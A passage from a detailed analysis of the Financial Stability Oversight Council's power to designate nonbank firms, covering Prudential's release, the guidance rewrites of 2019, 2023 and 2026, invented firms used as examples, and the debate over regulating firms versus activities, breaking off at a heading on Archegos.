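Jeremy Kress, a law professor, argued in *The Last SIFI*, an essay for the Stanford Law Review's website, that the Council had departed from its own procedures when it released Prudential, as it had in the MetLife case, but this time in the firm's favour. The Council had said in 2012 that its yearly reviews would focus on material changes at the firm or in its markets. Prudential had grown, and its repurchase agreements, securities lending and derivatives had all increased. Kress concluded that the Council had instead decided that its predecessors were wrong to designate the firm in 2013, which he thought its procedures did not allow.

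The 2012 wording is looser than that. The Council said that it "expects" its reviews to focus on changes, which does not rule out considering anything else. The test in the Act is whether the company "no longer meets" the standard, and Woodall pointed out in the AIG case that an exclusive focus on changes might not fit that test. If the Council decided that a firm had never been a threat, it would be strange for the law to require continued supervision because nothing had changed since the firm's designation. Kress also went too far in writing that the Council had shown no material reduction in risk, since leverage and banks' exposure had fallen.

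But the *Fox Television* rule on changes of position, which had counted against the Council in MetLife's case, applied here too. The Council wrote that it had done "additional analyses", without saying outright that it now rejected the 2013 reasoning. A careful judge might have asked it to explain the difference.

Kress's objections to the evidence are stronger. He faulted all three sets of withdrawal rates, for the reasons the Council had half admitted, and he noted that A.M. Best's analysts had given the Council no data behind their assumptions. The Council could have built a model of its own. (A.M. Best's rates were at least the harshest of the three, so reliance on them did not obviously favour Prudential.)

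His best example is SRISK, a widely used academic measure of how much capital a firm would lack after a severe fall in the stock market. Prudential ranked third on it among US financial companies, behind only Citigroup and Goldman Sachs. The Council set this ranking aside, partly because it thought SRISK did not suit the long-term business of an insurer. A year earlier it had cited a low SRISK in support of releasing AIG, which is also an insurer. That reference was in a footnote and probably did not affect the decision. But using a measure only when it favours release is the kind of inconsistency that courts look for in arbitrary and capricious review.

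Kress also accused the Council of ignoring how well other regulators supervised Prudential, which the Act requires it to consider. His wording goes too far, since the Council spent several pages on New Jersey's new powers. But it redacted what New Jersey had done with those powers, so outsiders could not tell whether the state had used them. The trade article *Driverless insurance* reports that Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, has little faith in state supervision of large international insurers and was unimpressed by the handover.

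*Taking the Sock Out of FSOC* (Money and Banking, 2018) counted nearly 700 redactions in the Prudential decision. They hide the numbers that matter most, the amount customers could withdraw and the amount Prudential might have to sell, so neither supporters nor critics of the release can check them. GE had published a summary of its own request for release, so anyone could check the main claims in the 2016 decision. Money and Banking also warned that little now prevented a released firm from taking on new risk, and that a large bank might restructure itself to escape strict oversight.

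Insurance Journal's *Treasury Erases 'Too-Big-to-Fail' Label on Prudential* (2018) printed a statement in which Mnuchin defended the decision. He cited extensive engagement with Prudential and a detailed analysis showing that there was "not a significant risk that the company could pose a threat". That is easier to show than that the company's distress could not pose a threat. It also made likelihood part of the decision a year before the Council changed its guidance to require considering it.

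Prudential may well have deserved release. The main danger it posed had always depended on a mass withdrawal that the Council's insurance expert thought unrealistic, and the Council was entitled to change its mind and agree with him. But it explained the change less candidly than it could have and chose its evidence selectively. Kress thinks Prudential simply waited for friendlier officials. The company's letters are consistent with that, but also with waiting for a court ruling that would have affected its case.

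### What designation did to the firms

The effect on size was uneven:

| Firm | Total assets, from designation to release | What the Council mainly relied on | Vote for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital | Down 52 percent | Sales of businesses, less short-term funding | Unanimous, one recused |
| AIG | Down roughly 10 percent | Smaller role in capital markets, lower estimate of forced sales | 6 to 3, one recused |
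| Prudential | Up 17 percent | Lower estimate of forced sales, lower leverage, state supervision | Unanimous |

The baseline for GE Capital and Prudential is the end of 2012, and the AIG figure comes from Kress. MetLife also shrank, by nearly 20 percent, when it separated its US retail business. Designation may have made three of the four firms safer, but each had other reasons to shrink, and separating the causes would require a comparison with similar firms that were never designated.

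The direct burden on the insurers was supervision. At Prudential, the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had six examiners on site and carried out about ten to twelve reviews a year, on subjects such as capital planning and the company's plan for its own failure. Prudential, which was seeking release at the time, estimated the extra compliance cost at $135 million a year, a figure Kress takes from press reports. That was about 0.2 percent of the company's 2017 revenue of $59.7 billion.

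The larger cost that designated insurers feared was extra capital, but the Federal Reserve never required them to hold it. In 2016 it asked for comment on two possible approaches to insurers' capital and proposed other standards and reporting rules, but it had finalized none of these when Prudential was released in October 2018.

Insurers may still have acted on what they expected designation to bring. Prudential told the Council that it had cut its leverage and its use of senior debt and had strengthened its liquidity planning. A supervisor would want these changes, but the company might have made them anyway. Investors also seem to have expected designation to be costly, since MetLife's shares rose when it won in court, though one company's shares on one day are thin evidence. Critics such as Noreika feared the opposite effect, that designation would reassure a firm's lenders by marking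 it as too big to fail.

Because the capital rules were missing, the insurers were never subject to the full regime, so opponents could not show that it was ruinous and supporters could not show that it made insurers safer. The record is better evidence about the threat of designation, and a firm's ability to outlast it, than about the standards Congress meant designation to impose.

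## The guidance rewritten in 2019, 2023 and 2026

The Council was still applying its 2012 guidance when it released Prudential from designation in October 2018. The Treasury had recommended a different approach in November 2017, and the Council adopted most of it in new guidance in December 2019. In November 2023, under President Biden, the Council replaced the 2019 guidance and largely returned to the 2012 approach. On 25 March 2026, under President Trump again, it proposed to bring back the 2019 approach with several additions. Congress left the two grounds for designation in section 113 unchanged throughout, so each version describes a different way of using the same power.

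| Point | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do activities come first? | No | Yes | No, the Council may start with any of its powers | Yes |
| What is a "threat"? | Impairment severe enough to do significant damage to the economy | Impairment sufficient to do severe damage to the economy | Events or conditions that could substantially impair the financial system's ability to support economic activity | As in 2019 |
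| Likelihood assessment | No, although three categories concerned "vulnerability" | Yes | No | Yes, as part of the benefits |
| Cost-benefit analysis | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Number of stages | Three | Two | Two | Two |
| Off-ramp before designation | No formal one | Informal: the firm hears which risks the Council sees | Informal, as in 2019 | The Council identifies remedies and generally expects them within 180 days |

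### What the Council changed in 2019

Under the 2012 guidance, the Council could start by evaluating a single firm. In 2019 it committed itself to an activities-based approach, in which it would look across the financial system for risky products and practices, ask the agencies that regulate them to act, and consider a single firm only if their action did not address the risk. The Council expected to do so "only in rare instances", for example when a firm's risky business lay outside every financial regulator's authority. It gave two reasons for this approach, which it repeated in its latest proposal, Federal Register (2026). Acting across a whole market would avoid putting one company at a disadvantage to its rivals, and existing regulators knew the firms and products better than the Council did.

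If the Council did consider designating a single firm, it would estimate how likely the firm was to fall into distress, and would designate it only if the expected benefits justified the expected costs. The Council adopted both requirements by choice, though the government had resisted them in court in MetLife's case, where Judge Collyer faulted the Council on both points.

In 2019 the Council abolished the numerical screen that had formed Stage 1, leaving two stages of review. An insurer like the invented Calder Life could previously use the 2012 thresholds to work out whether it faced closer review, which no firm has been able to do since. In return, the Council would contact a firm while the review was still preliminary, and the firm could then submit material and meet staff. The Council also rescinded its 2015 procedures but kept many of their protections, including an oral hearing every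 five years for a designated firm.

The Council also raised the threshold for a threat. In 2012 a firm's distress had to be capable of causing "significant damage" to the broader economy, and from 2019 the damage had to be "severe". The Council did not quantify either term, so nobody can say how much more lost output "severe" requires. The change would matter most in court, where a firm could concede significant damage and still argue that the Council had not proved its case.

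### What the Council took out in 2023

In April 2023 the Council proposed to undo most of this. It received 47 letters on its draft guidance and 37 on a companion document about how it analyses risk. On 3 November it adopted both unanimously, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FSOC Approves Analytic Framework for Financial Stability Risks*.

In the Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023), the Council called the activities-first order, the cost-benefit analysis and the likelihood assessment "inappropriate prerequisites". It argued that the activities-first order made it wait for other regulators before it could even look at a firm. It noted that Congress had not listed cost among the statutory factors, and it thought financial crises too unpredictable for a useful estimate. Congress had not asked for a likelihood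 assessment either, and the Council feared that an official estimate of a firm's chances of failing could start a run on the firm. (Reviews are confidential, so a run would require a leak or would come after designation, when the Council publishes its reasons.)

Some commenters argued that the MetLife ruling obliged the Council to consider cost and likelihood. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2023) reported that the Council was not persuaded. The Council's position was legally riskier on cost than on likelihood, because Collyer had based her cost ruling partly on the Act and not only on the 2012 guidance.

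The Council put designation "on equal footing" with its other powers but expected to keep dealing with most risks through existing regulators. Its procedure for reviewing a firm hardly changed from 2019.

#### A separate document for the analysis

The Council's 2012 and 2019 guidance combined its method for assessing risks with its procedure for designating firms. In 2023 the Council separated them so that it could study a risk before deciding which power to use. It published the method in its *Analytic Framework for Financial Stability Risk Identification, Assessment, and Response* (2023), which lists eight vulnerabilities, including leverage, short-term funding and operational risks, with sample measurements for each. The framework also adds contagion to the three transmission channels in the 2012 guidance. Contagion occurs when trouble at one firm makes people doubt similar firms, even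 those that have no dealings with it.

Several commenters wanted numerical thresholds, and some suggested a sliding scale. The Council refused, because a figure that is informative in one industry may mean nothing in another. One commenter warned that firms would manage their business to suit the sample measurements. The Council answered that this could serve its purposes if it led firms to reduce their risks.

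The Council's draft defined "financial stability" as the financial system's resilience to events that could impair its ability to support economic activity, but it did not define a threat to that stability. Some commenters pointed out that even a trivial impairment might then count as a threat. The Council therefore added a definition of a threat as events or conditions that could "substantially impair" the system's ability to support economic activity.

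The 2023 definition is easier to meet than the 2019 one because the Council does not have to show that the harm reaches the wider economy. A substantial loss of the financial system's capacity to lend or handle payments is enough. The definition also uses "could", whereas Collyer had relied on the word "would" in the 2012 definition to demand something close to a prediction. The Council's 2026 proposal returns to "would", requiring an impairment that "would be sufficient" to inflict severe damage, so a firm designated under it could make MetLife's argument.

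### New kinds of risk in the 2026 proposal

The Council's 2026 proposal would put its method and procedure back into one text and rescind the separate framework. It would also distinguish two levels of danger, which the Council bases on the different words Congress used in sections 112 and 113. A "risk" to financial stability would be something that could do significant damage to the economy, and the Council could take it up with regulators. Only a "threat", which could do severe damage, would justify designation.

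The largest addition is that the Council would consider economic growth and economic security when it looks for risks. By economic security it means the nation's ability to preserve "fiscal capacity, productive dynamism, and access to critical resources and markets". The Council would add impediments to either one to its list of vulnerabilities, which also includes leverage and short-term funding. This would let it treat a regulation as a source of instability. It would work with its member agencies to consider whether financial rules impose "undue burdens" on growth, whereas the lessons of 2008 were mostly about rules that were missing or too weak.

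Congress gave the Council some basis for this by requiring its annual report to include recommendations on the efficiency and competitiveness of US markets. But the Council offers no way to measure an impediment, or to tell one that endangers the financial system from one that merely slows the economy. The same proposal drops "destabilizing activities" from the 2023 list because the Council considers the item poorly defined and circular. Commenters made that complaint in 2023, and the Council responded with examples, such as trading practices that make a market much more volatile. The new item is open to a similar complaint, since almost any policy that somebody considers bad for growth could qualify.

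Asset valuations are a more conventional addition. The Council would look at assets whose prices could fall sharply and at who would bear the losses, which are larger when portfolios are concentrated and smaller when holders have hedged. The collateral demands on AIG in 2007 and 2008 are an example. The Council does not suggest how to tell when a price is too high.

The proposal would also broaden the sources of risk the Council considers to include deliberate acts by governments or other groups, as well as accidents and market movements. This fits its emphasis on economic security. In the summer of 2026, the Treasury ran an exercise on geopolitical risk as part of the Council's work on the subject.

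### One lender under the 2023 guidance

Harbour Finance, an invented company, lends to trucking firms and small manufacturers. It has $120 billion in assets, mostly loans that last several years, and $10 billion in equity. It funds itself partly with $45 billion of commercial paper that falls due within 90 days, and money market funds hold $25 billion of that paper. It has only $6 billion in cash and government bonds. It makes about 30 percent of the country's truck loans. State agencies license its lending and the SEC regulates its disclosures to investors, but no agency supervises its whole balance sheet.

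Under the 2023 guidance, staff committees would spot Harbour's funding in their routine monitoring and report it to the Deputies Committee, a group of senior officials from the member agencies. The Council could then ask the SEC to tighten the limits on what money market funds may hold, but it would not have to do so before opening a Stage 1 review of Harbour.

In Stage 1, staff would work mainly from public data and regulators' files. Harbour would receive notice at least 60 days before the Council voted on whether to move to Stage 2, and could send in evidence and meet the staff during that time. In Stage 2, the Council would collect confidential information from Harbour and ask whether the company's distress, or its activities, could substantially impair the financial system's ability to support economic activity. The main evidence would be the money market funds' holdings and Harbour's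 share of truck lending. The Council would not estimate how likely Harbour was to fail or what designation would cost it.

If the Council proposed designation, Harbour could ask for a hearing before the final vote. It could also try to end the review by becoming safer. If it replaced most of its commercial paper with five-year bonds, the Council might well drop the case. Staff would have told Harbour which risks concerned them, but the Council has not committed to saying what changes would be enough.

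### The same lender under the 2026 proposal

Under the 2026 proposal, the Council would start with the practice of funding long loans with short-term paper, wherever it occurs. It would ask what shock could set off trouble, how the trouble would spread, how much it would harm the financial system, and whether it could significantly damage the economy. If the Council concluded that a wave of trucking bankruptcies would scare the money market funds away from other lenders' paper as well as Harbour's, and that many businesses would lose their credit for months, it would turn to the regulators. It expects much of this work to be informal and private.

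#### A letter to the SEC

If informal talks produced nothing, the Council could use a new procedure. It would notify the SEC of the risk in writing and ask for a detailed reply by a set date, covering the agency's planned actions, their likely effects and a timetable.

The Council could not force the SEC to do any of it. It could follow up with a formal public recommendation under section 120, but those are not binding either. The Council has started that procedure only once, in 2012, and never issued a final recommendation. A recommendation also takes longer than the letter, because the Council must consult the agency and invite public comment, and under the proposal either the agency or the Council would have to compare costs and benefits. In the letter, the Council asks the SEC to put a position in writing, though the SEC would have no legal duty to reply.

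This procedure would help least where no agency has power over a practice, because the Council then has no regulator to write to. It can instead ask Congress for legislation or consider designating a firm.

#### 180 days to fix the problem

The Council could open a review of Harbour if the regulators' response was inadequate and designation could deal with the danger effectively. The 60-day notice and the meetings with staff would be much the same as in 2023. But the Council would now also intend to identify steps that Harbour or its regulators could take, and would generally expect them to deal with material risks within 180 days. For example, it might tell Harbour to cut its commercial paper from $45 billion to $20 billion and hold $15 billion in cash and government bonds. If Harbour did so, the Council could end the review.

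Firms and their supporters had long complained that nobody told a company what it had to do to avoid designation or be released from it, and this off-ramp addresses that complaint. It works much better for problems that can be fixed quickly. Harbour could probably replace $25 billion of short-term paper in six months if markets were calm. GE Capital needed about a year to sell enough of its business to satisfy the Council, and it had started selling before that year began. The Council allows extra time for "necessary administrative procedures", such as a regulator's rulemaking, but does not say whether a firm that needs two years to restructure would get that long.

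The Council would also gain influence over Harbour without having to prove anything. It could privately suggest changes to the company's funding before holding a hearing or making a decision that a court could review, and Harbour would have a strong reason to agree. Agreeing would probably cost Harbour less than designation. But outsiders might never learn what the Council asked for or why, because it does not intend to name a firm before a final designation.

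#### Weighing likelihood and cost

If Harbour did too little, the Council could move to Stage 2. It would need to find that Harbour could cause severe damage to the economy, and then that the expected benefits of designating it justified the costs. The main benefit would be making a financial crisis less likely or less severe. That calculation would include the chance that Harbour fails.

Suppose the chance of a financial crisis in any year is 5 percent. In a crisis, Harbour would have a 20 percent chance of failing, and its failure would cost the economy $200 billion. If Federal Reserve supervision cut Harbour's chance of failing in a crisis to 10 percent, designation would be worth 0.05 × 0.10 × $200 billion, or $1 billion a year. If designation costs $600 million a year, the benefits justify it.

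Now suppose that Harbour's chance of failing in a crisis is 8 percent and that supervision would cut it to 4 percent. The benefit falls to 0.05 × 0.04 × $200 billion, or $400 million a year, and the Council should not designate Harbour. Harbour's failure would do as much harm as before, but the result has changed because of a probability that nobody can measure well and that the Council would not have used under the 2023 guidance.

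The Council suggests several ways to estimate the chance of distress. One is "distance to default", which compares the market value of a firm's assets with its debts, adjusted for how much that value usually moves. The Council could also use statistical models based on capital, or look at the history of similar firms that got into trouble. Where it cannot produce a number, it would rely on judgement about the same features. It would assume general financial stress and a weak economy, as it did in 2012 when assessing the effects of distress.

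The Council adds that it "will not seek to determine" that a firm's distress is reasonably likely. It could therefore still designate a firm that will probably survive, if that firm's failure would do enough harm. This partly answers Jacob Lew's objection that the Council exists to deal with very unlikely events. However, the Council does not say how low a probability would be too low, and it asked the public for suggestions.

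The Council would count the costs of supervision, stress tests and holding more liquid assets. It would also count the cost of extra capital, minus the benefits to taxpayers and the firm's other creditors, which addresses the objection that capital is partly a safeguard. Because the Federal Reserve writes its standards only after a designation, the Council might estimate the costs for a bank-like firm from the rules for bank holding companies with at least $250 billion in assets. That could overstate Harbour's costs, since it is less than half that size.

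The Council would also consider the effect on borrowers. It expects designating one lender to make little difference to credit in a market with many, but the effect could be material in a concentrated market, and Harbour makes 30 percent of truck loans. Harbour's market share therefore counts both for and against designation, because truckers might pay more for loans if it were designated but might be unable to borrow at all if it failed.

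The Council's proposed ways to judge the benefit of designating a firm include SRISK, an estimate of the firm's capital shortfall in a crisis. In 2018, however, the Council set SRISK aside when the measure ranked Prudential among the riskiest US financial companies.

#### How long it would take

If the Council gave the SEC 90 days to reply and then gave Harbour 180 days to change its funding, nine months would pass before Stage 2 began. All of Harbour's commercial paper would fall due within the first three months, so its lenders could stop lending to it long before the Council reached a decision. Under the 2023 guidance, the Council could reach Stage 2 in a little over two months if its staff were ready.

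The Council could still use its emergency power to designate Harbour without the usual notice and hearing. In the proposal, the Council acknowledges that the new approach's main drawback is that it could delay action on a threat that designation would handle better.

Under the 2026 proposal, the Council would generally expect to release a designated firm that had adequately dealt with the dangers the Council identified, provided no new ones had appeared. Staff would try to give feedback on changes the firm was considering. In its yearly reviews, the Council would consider whether changes since the designation had brought the firm below the statutory standard. The Council could easily defend GE Capital's release on that test. Prudential's would be harder to defend, because it was based largely on a new estimate of how customers would behave and the company had grown.

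### Why the guidance can keep changing

The Council needs the votes of two-thirds of its members to designate a firm, but a simple majority can rewrite the guidance. Most agencies must publish a draft and consider public comments before they make a binding rule, but the Administrative Procedure Act exempts interpretive guidance. The Council gave up this exemption for its designation guidance in March 2019, when it committed itself in a rule (12 CFR 1310.3) not to amend or withdraw the guidance without public notice and an opportunity to comment.

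The 2019 rule slows changes to the guidance but does not prevent them. In 2023 the Council took a little over six months to go from draft to final vote, and the new guidance took effect in January 2024. The Council has to consider comments but does not have to follow them. It could presumably repeal the rule, although that would attract attention and might weaken its position in court.

The rule covers only the guidance printed as an appendix to the Council's regulations. The 2023 framework, which contains the definition of a threat, is a separate document, so the Council could change or withdraw it without taking comments, though it did ask for them in 2023. If the Council adopts the 2026 proposal, the definition will move back into the appendix, and a later Council would have to take comments before changing it.

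Because the guidance is not binding, the Council could also depart from it in a particular case. Citing the *Fox Television* decision, it acknowledges in the proposal that it would have to admit the change and give reasons.

The 2019 and 2023 rewrites both came late in an administration's term. The Council published the 2019 guidance about a year before President Trump's first term ended, and the 2023 guidance took effect a year before President Biden left office. Officials who disagreed with each version therefore inherited it soon after its adoption, and a firm facing a long review could not be sure which version would apply at the end. In its 2026 proposal, the Council includes uncertainty from another change among the expected costs.

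Congress could end this cycle by passing a law. One bill, the FSOC Improvement Act, would write the activities-first order into statute, so the Council could no longer reverse it by a vote, and a designated firm could argue in court that the Council had not tried the alternatives. The bill had not become law by the time of the March 2026 proposal, in which the Council describes the activities-first order as its own choice and says the Dodd-Frank Act leaves it "broad discretion" over how to respond to risks. Fixing the order would not by itself settle how severe a threat must be, which the Council has now defined in three different ways.

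### Where the 2026 proposal stands

Comments on the proposal closed on 14 May 2026. On 15 July, Treasury staff presented them to the Council, which "will continue to work toward finalizing the guidance", according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the meeting. The heads or representatives of nine voting agencies attended, but the attendance list includes nobody for the tenth voting seat, which belongs to the independent member with insurance expertise.

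The Council met again on 29 September. Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience and Regulatory* (2026) reports that the Council discussed financial conditions, household finances and the banking agencies' work to simplify their rules, and approved a $9.3 million budget for fiscal year 2027. The budget for fiscal year 2024 was $11 million.

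As of early December 2026, the Council does not appear to have voted on a final text or published its 2026 annual report. Until it adopts the proposal, the 2023 guidance and framework remain in force. The Council could therefore still legally open a review of a single firm without first trying an activities-based approach, although its current members have proposed to give up that option.

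## Firms or activities: the dispute and the evidence since 2018

Each time the Council rewrote its guidance, it took a side in an older argument about whether regulators should supervise risky firms or risky practices. Both sides can check their claims against several episodes of financial stress since 2018, when the Council released the last firm from designation.

### The case for starting with activities

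Most advocates of an activities-based approach would let the Council keep its power over firms as a backstop. Jeffrey Dinwoodie, a lawyer who had served at the Treasury and the SEC, took this position in testimony to a House subcommittee (*Written Statement of Jeffrey T. Dinwoodie*, 2024).

The argument begins with competition. If the Council designates one of five firms that sell the same product, that firm bears the cost, customers can move to the other four, and the risk stays in the system. Dinwoodie adds that designation could instead distort competition in the firm's favor, because investors might take it as a sign that the government would support the firm.

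Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz (2019), in *Regulating Entities and Activities*, reply that the uneven treatment is deliberate. They argue that it gives firms a reason not to become dangerous, that it offsets the cheap borrowing firms get when lenders expect a rescue, and that a firm can escape it by cutting its risk. Uneven treatment works only if the Council picks the right firms. The Congressional Research Service examined the public designations together with confidential memoranda on firms the Council had dropped before Stage 3. According to Schwarcz and Zaring's *Regulation by Threat*, the reviewers thought each designation had identified a plausible threat, but they could not show that the Council was more likely to designate firms that posed greater threats.

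Advocates of an activities-first approach also argue that existing regulators know their industries better. Dinwoodie doubts that the Federal Reserve has any demonstrated expertise in asset management, and thinks supervising asset managers would distract it from banks and monetary policy. ICI, the mutual fund industry's trade group, similarly argues in *Establishing Certainty in Financial Regulations* that remedies designed for bank-like risks suit funds badly.

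This argument is persuasive for asset managers, which the Council itself decided in 2014 to approach through their activities, but less so for insurers. State commissioners mostly protect the policyholders of individual insurance companies and have little experience with a large group's other businesses. Kress and colleagues also point out that a regulator can know a product without seeing how it connects firms. When an insurer lends securities to a broker, the state regulator sees only the insurer's side, while the Federal Reserve can often see both.

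The remaining premise is that designation marks a firm as too big to fail, so that lenders charge it too little and it takes more risk. A competitor of GE Capital made this complaint in court, but the judges dismissed it in 2015 for lack of standing, without deciding whether it was true. Share prices suggest instead that designation cost owners more than any guarantee was worth. On the day the MetLife ruling became public, Prudential, which was still designated, rose 1.6 percent, and MetLife rose more. But borrowing costs would be more direct evidence of a guarantee.

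Lenders may also expect a rescue whether or not the Council has designated a firm, since the government saved AIG without a list. Congress has since barred the Federal Reserve from emergency lending designed to save one company, and a lending programme must now be open to at least five companies. Kress and colleagues doubt that this would stop determined officials, who could write a broad programme with one firm in mind or help the firm become a bank holding company, as Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley did in 2008. A formal list could still make lenders more confident of a rescue.

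### The case for keeping designation usable

The Council can only recommend rules on an activity, and an agency can decline to adopt them if it explains why in writing. Kress and colleagues say an agency might decline for reasons including pressure from the industry it regulates, resentment at interference, and reluctance to spend staff and political capital on somebody else's idea. They think giving up designation would make the Council "a glorified think tank". In a 2019 letter that Dinwoodie quotes, Janet Yellen and other former officials warned that putting activities first would "neuter the designation authority".

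Sometimes no federal agency has the power to act. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal law generally does not override state insurance law unless it deals specifically with insurance, so a Council recommendation about the withdrawal terms of life policies would have to go to the states, each of which decides for itself. The SEC registers hedge fund managers and collects reports from them, but Kress and colleagues write that it lacks the power to restrict the funds' trading practices. Other areas have too many regulators. For example, nine federal financial regulators, the Treasury and state agencies all oversee cybersecurity at financial firms.

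The most fundamental objection is that firms fail as a whole. AIG ran its credit default swaps and its securities lending from different subsidiaries, but when its trading partners began to doubt AIG, they demanded cash from both. Rules for each activity can miss this risk. For example, a hypothetical broker, Northgate, borrows $10 billion in each of three short-term markets, and a rule for each market requires enough cash to cover a sudden 30 percent withdrawal. Northgate therefore holds $9 billion, almost enough to survive if any one market closed completely. But if lenders lose faith in Northgate itself, they can demand $30 billion across all three markets at once.

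Regulators could raise each requirement to 100 percent, but that would burden every firm in those markets because of a danger that only a few present. A supervisor of the whole firm could instead set one requirement based on all the firm's borrowing and how easily it could sell its assets.

Kress and colleagues add that firms can adapt to a rule about an activity by inventing a slightly different one, but can't as easily stop being large and heavily indebted. They also argue that designation helps if a firm fails. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation can take over a collapsing financial company, keep its subsidiaries running, and turn its long-term lenders into shareholders. This is much easier if the firm has already filed a living will and issued enough long-term debt, and only designation would require a nonbank to do either.

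They go too far in saying that the MetLife ruling and the 2019 approach required a calculation that nobody can make, the probability of a systemic failure, because there are so few past examples. Economists since Frank Knight have distinguished measurable risk from uncertainty that can't be measured, and a financial crisis is mostly a case of uncertainty. But Judge Collyer did not ask for a statistical forecast, and the Council's 2026 proposal would let it use judgement where it has no number. The better criticism is that a firm's lawyers could challenge any such judgement in court, which would make the Council slower to act.

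### Where the two sides actually disagree

Hardly anyone in this debate wants only one approach. The Congressional Research Service's *Activities-Based Regulation and Systemic Risk* notes that the two can be used together. Kress and colleagues themselves think rules on activities work better when many firms hold the same assets and would sell them together, or when the danger comes from connections between firms. But they would require Congress to create a single regulator with authority over an activity wherever it occurs, which Congress has shown no sign of doing.

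The disagreement is about whether the Council should address activities before firms, and the delay this causes. An activities-first approach requires the Council to wait until other agencies' responses fall short, which matters most when lenders can withdraw funding within weeks. Under the alternative, the Council may turn to a firm early, with weaker evidence that nothing else would work.

The activities-first approach has support in both parties. The FSOC Improvement Act, which would write it into law, passed the House in February 2026 with sponsors from both parties, and senators from both parties have introduced a companion bill. Malinconico (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, sees "widespread agreement in Congress" that designation should be a last resort. Supporters of a usable designation power might accept the activities-first approach if it came with deadlines. The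 bill's effect would depend on how long the Council had to spend on alternatives to designation.

### Does the threat of designation discipline other firms?

Schwarcz and Zaring offered a different defence of the designation power in 2017. They conceded that the Council cannot identify dangerous firms precisely, but argued that it doesn't need to. If designation is costly and its criteria are vague, every large nonbank has a reason to avoid activities that might get it designated. Other regulators also have a reason to control the risks in their own industries, because otherwise the Federal Reserve may start supervising firms in them.

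On this view, much of what critics dislike is useful. Uncertainty about the test is part of the deterrent, because a firm that knew the exact test could take as much risk as it allowed. The lack of a clear path to release is also part of the deterrent. The Council could have a large effect while designating very few firms.

The best evidence that the threat of designation has an effect concerns a regulator, the SEC. In 2012, when the SEC had stalled on money market fund reform, Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner urged the Council to consider designation as well as formally recommending reforms. The SEC adopted reforms in 2014. Schwarcz and Zaring think it probably would have refused without the threat, though they acknowledge the final rules were weaker than the Council's proposals. But the SEC's chair had reportedly asked for the Council's help, so the threat at most strengthened one side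 of a divided commission.

The threat is also weaker against some regulators than others, because the agencies that might lose authority sit on the Council and vote. Schwarcz and Zaring note that the head of the credit union regulator publicly reassured credit unions that designation was extremely unlikely. Insurers had no federal regulator to defend them this way, which may help explain why the Council designated so many of them.

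Most of the evidence about firms comes from ones the Council had already designated. Schwarcz and Zaring, for example, cite GE Capital's sales, AIG's restructuring and MetLife's plan to separate its US retail business. These cases show that designation may change a designated firm, but they are weak evidence about firms that only feared it. The closest example involving undesignated firms is that several insurers, including Hartford Financial, sold their banks after the crisis to get away from the Federal Reserve. Hartford had bought a lender in 2009 to qualify for government money. Those insurers were escaping supervision that came with owning a bank, so their sales are better evidence of a dislike of the Federal Reserve than of a fear of the Council.

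A proper test would compare firms on either side of the 2012 thresholds. If the threat of designation worked, firms with slightly more than $50 billion in assets and short-term debt above the threshold should have cut that debt faster than similar firms with less than $50 billion, which did not face the screen. The difference should have narrowed after the MetLife ruling and again after 2019, when designation became less likely, and perhaps widened after 2023. Board papers showing that a company dropped a plan because it feared designation would be stronger evidence. Schwarcz and Zaring offer neither kind of evidence.

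Some statements from industry, on the other side of the dispute, support them. Malinconico writes that, because of the threat of bank-style regulation, "nonbanks afraid to grow will innovate less". If she is right, the threat affects even firms that the Council never designates. But she is arguing for looser guidance and gives no examples. A firm can also avoid growth without avoiding risk, since a small firm with a lot of overnight debt may be more fragile than a large one with none.

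The threat of designation also has to be believable to deter firms. Money and Banking's *FSOC and Systemic Risk* (2017) argued that the Treasury's plan set the bar for designation too high and would weaken its deterrent effect, as the MetLife ruling already had. After two years of Steven Mnuchin's leadership, the Center for American Progress made the related criticism that Congress had designed the Council assuming that officials committed to its mission would always run it. Since a Treasury Secretary can veto any designation, a firm that expects a friendly Secretary has little to fear for four years. By the thesis's own logic, the Council's deterrent has been weak for most of the time since 2018.

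### What the stress since 2018 can show

No firm has been under designation since October 2018, but this does not show whether the power was needed. Nobody can observe how the same years would have gone with a few large nonbanks under Federal Reserve supervision, and emergency lending in 2020 hid how much damage nonbank distress would otherwise have done. Each episode can still show whether there was a firm the Council could have designated and whether supervising it would have helped.

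#### Money market funds, March 2020

As the pandemic spread, investors pulled money out of prime money market funds, which hold short-term debt of banks and companies. Publicly offered funds for institutions lost about 30 percent of their assets in two weeks. On 18 March the Federal Reserve announced a programme to finance purchases of the funds' assets, and the withdrawals slowed.

The Council could legally have designated a large fund or its manager, as Geithner had suggested eight years earlier. But the episode favours rules on the activity, because investors were leaving a type of fund and stricter supervision of one or two funds would have done little for the others.

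But the SEC had already written those rules. Its 2014 reforms allowed a prime fund to charge a fee or suspend withdrawals if its most liquid assets fell below 30 percent of the total. Many investors appear to have left before their fund reached that level, so a rule meant to stop runs gave them a reason to withdraw early. In 2023 the SEC removed the link between that threshold and fees or suspensions, and made funds hold more liquid assets. An expert agency with full authority had acted on the Council's concern, yet the government still had to step in less than six years after the 2014 reforms.

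#### The Treasury market, March 2020

In the same weeks, foreign governments, mutual funds and hedge funds all sold US government bonds to raise cash. Some hedge funds had borrowed heavily to buy bonds while selling futures contracts on them, to profit from a small price difference. When prices swung and lenders and clearing houses demanded more cash, the funds had to sell quickly. Dealers could not absorb the bonds, and the Federal Reserve bought more than $1 trillion of them in about a month.

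Designation fits this episode poorly too, because many institutions were selling and no single hedge fund was responsible. But the activities-first approach also has a gap here, because the SEC has limited power over hedge funds. The SEC worked around this in December 2023 by requiring many more Treasury trades to pass through a clearing house, and later extended the deadlines to the end of 2026 and mid-2027. The main clearing house for those trades is the Fixed Income Clearing Corporation, one of the eight utilities the Council designated in 2012, so the remedy for a risky activity relies on close supervision of one firm.

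Dinwoodie, who worked at the SEC during the crisis, credits the Council with getting regulators used to working together. He quotes Jay Clayton, then the SEC's chair, as saying that years of doing so had given them "muscle memory" for the emergency. Clayton was judging his own record, but the claim is plausible. It supports having a council that meets regularly, whatever its powers.

#### Archegos, March 2021

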